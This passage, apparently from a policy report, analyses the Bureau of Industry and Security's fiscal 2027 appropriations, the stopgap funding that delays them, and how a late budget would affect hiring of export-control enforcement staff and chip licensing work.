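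BIS would have some freedom to avoid this, because the draft doesn't divide the $414.2 million between enforcement and licensing or reserve any of it for agents, officers abroad or AI chips. The committee was more specific about the International Trade Administration, which would have to spend at least $16.4 million on enforcing duties against unfairly priced or subsidised Chinese imports. The draft does allow BIS to pay informers, so the department could choose to act on the concerns about tips that members raised in July.

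The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement would require every agency in the bill, including BIS, to report any programme that runs more than 10% over its cost. It would also require inspectors general to review how agencies spend grant and contract money. These rules might reveal an overrun on a new data system, but they wouldn't show whether the new agents were stopping more diversion.

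The House committee also voted 32 to 25 for an amendment to restrict the purchase of data from third-party brokers. It is unclear from the amendment's one-line summary which agencies or kinds of data the restriction covers. A broad version could prevent BIS from buying some of the commercial records that CSIS wanted it to use for finding shell companies.

### Waiting under a stopgap

Congress had not settled BIS's budget when fiscal 2027 began on October 1. The House had passed a stopgap on September 1 (Heckman 2026, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*), and the resulting law keeps the government open until December 11. BIS gets about $46 million for those 72 days at its 2026 funding level. It would have received about $89 million if Congress had enacted the full request on time.

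BIS can still fill vacant positions that Congress funded for 2026, but it can't count on having the money to pay hundreds of additional agents. Meanwhile, it could draft job announcements and decide where to put people. If it made firm offers now and stopgap funding lasted all year, as it did in fiscal 2025, it would have to pay their salaries from its existing budget.

Another stopgap looks likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, expected one to run into February or March. The administration reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. A few senators also wanted to use the deadline to restrict funding for the war with Iran, so a shutdown remained possible.

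Congress can include exceptions, known as anomalies, in a stopgap funding bill for programmes that need more than the previous year's level. On November 23 the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of the anomalies it wanted. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes the most notable requests, including $5 billion for missile defence, over $21 billion for submarines and $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme. BIS is not among them. If it is missing from the full list too, the administration has decided that its proposed increase for BIS can wait until spring.

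The delay is awkward because large data centres need licences by mid-February under the new rule on remote access to chips. BIS would have to use its 2026 budget to handle those applications and start checking who uses the data centres.

Delay would also make the money harder to spend well. Under the Senate draft, BIS could spend $94 million at any time but would have to commit the other $320 million by September 30, 2027. If its existing work costs about $235 million, that leaves $85 million of new money to commit before the deadline. Suppose the bill became law at the end of March. All 370 new enforcement staff would cost about $90 million for the remaining six months, so BIS could spend the $85 million on them only if nearly everyone started on the first day. Most would still be waiting for background checks. BIS would have to find other uses for much of the money or let it expire. One-time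 purchases such as data systems would suit a late budget much better than salaries, though BIS would need to have the contracts ready.

Recruiting engineers may be even harder, because chip companies compete for the same people and, as Heckman notes, the president plans to freeze most federal workers' pay in January.

A stopgap into February or March would also leave the decision to the Congress elected in November 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the appropriations committees would formally have to start again, although negotiators could reuse the old figures. In fiscal 2026, the final amount fell between the two committees' figures. If that happened again, BIS would get between $414 million and $450 million, at least 76% more than it has now. If Congress extended the stopgap for the whole year without an exception for BIS, the bureau would get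 no increase.
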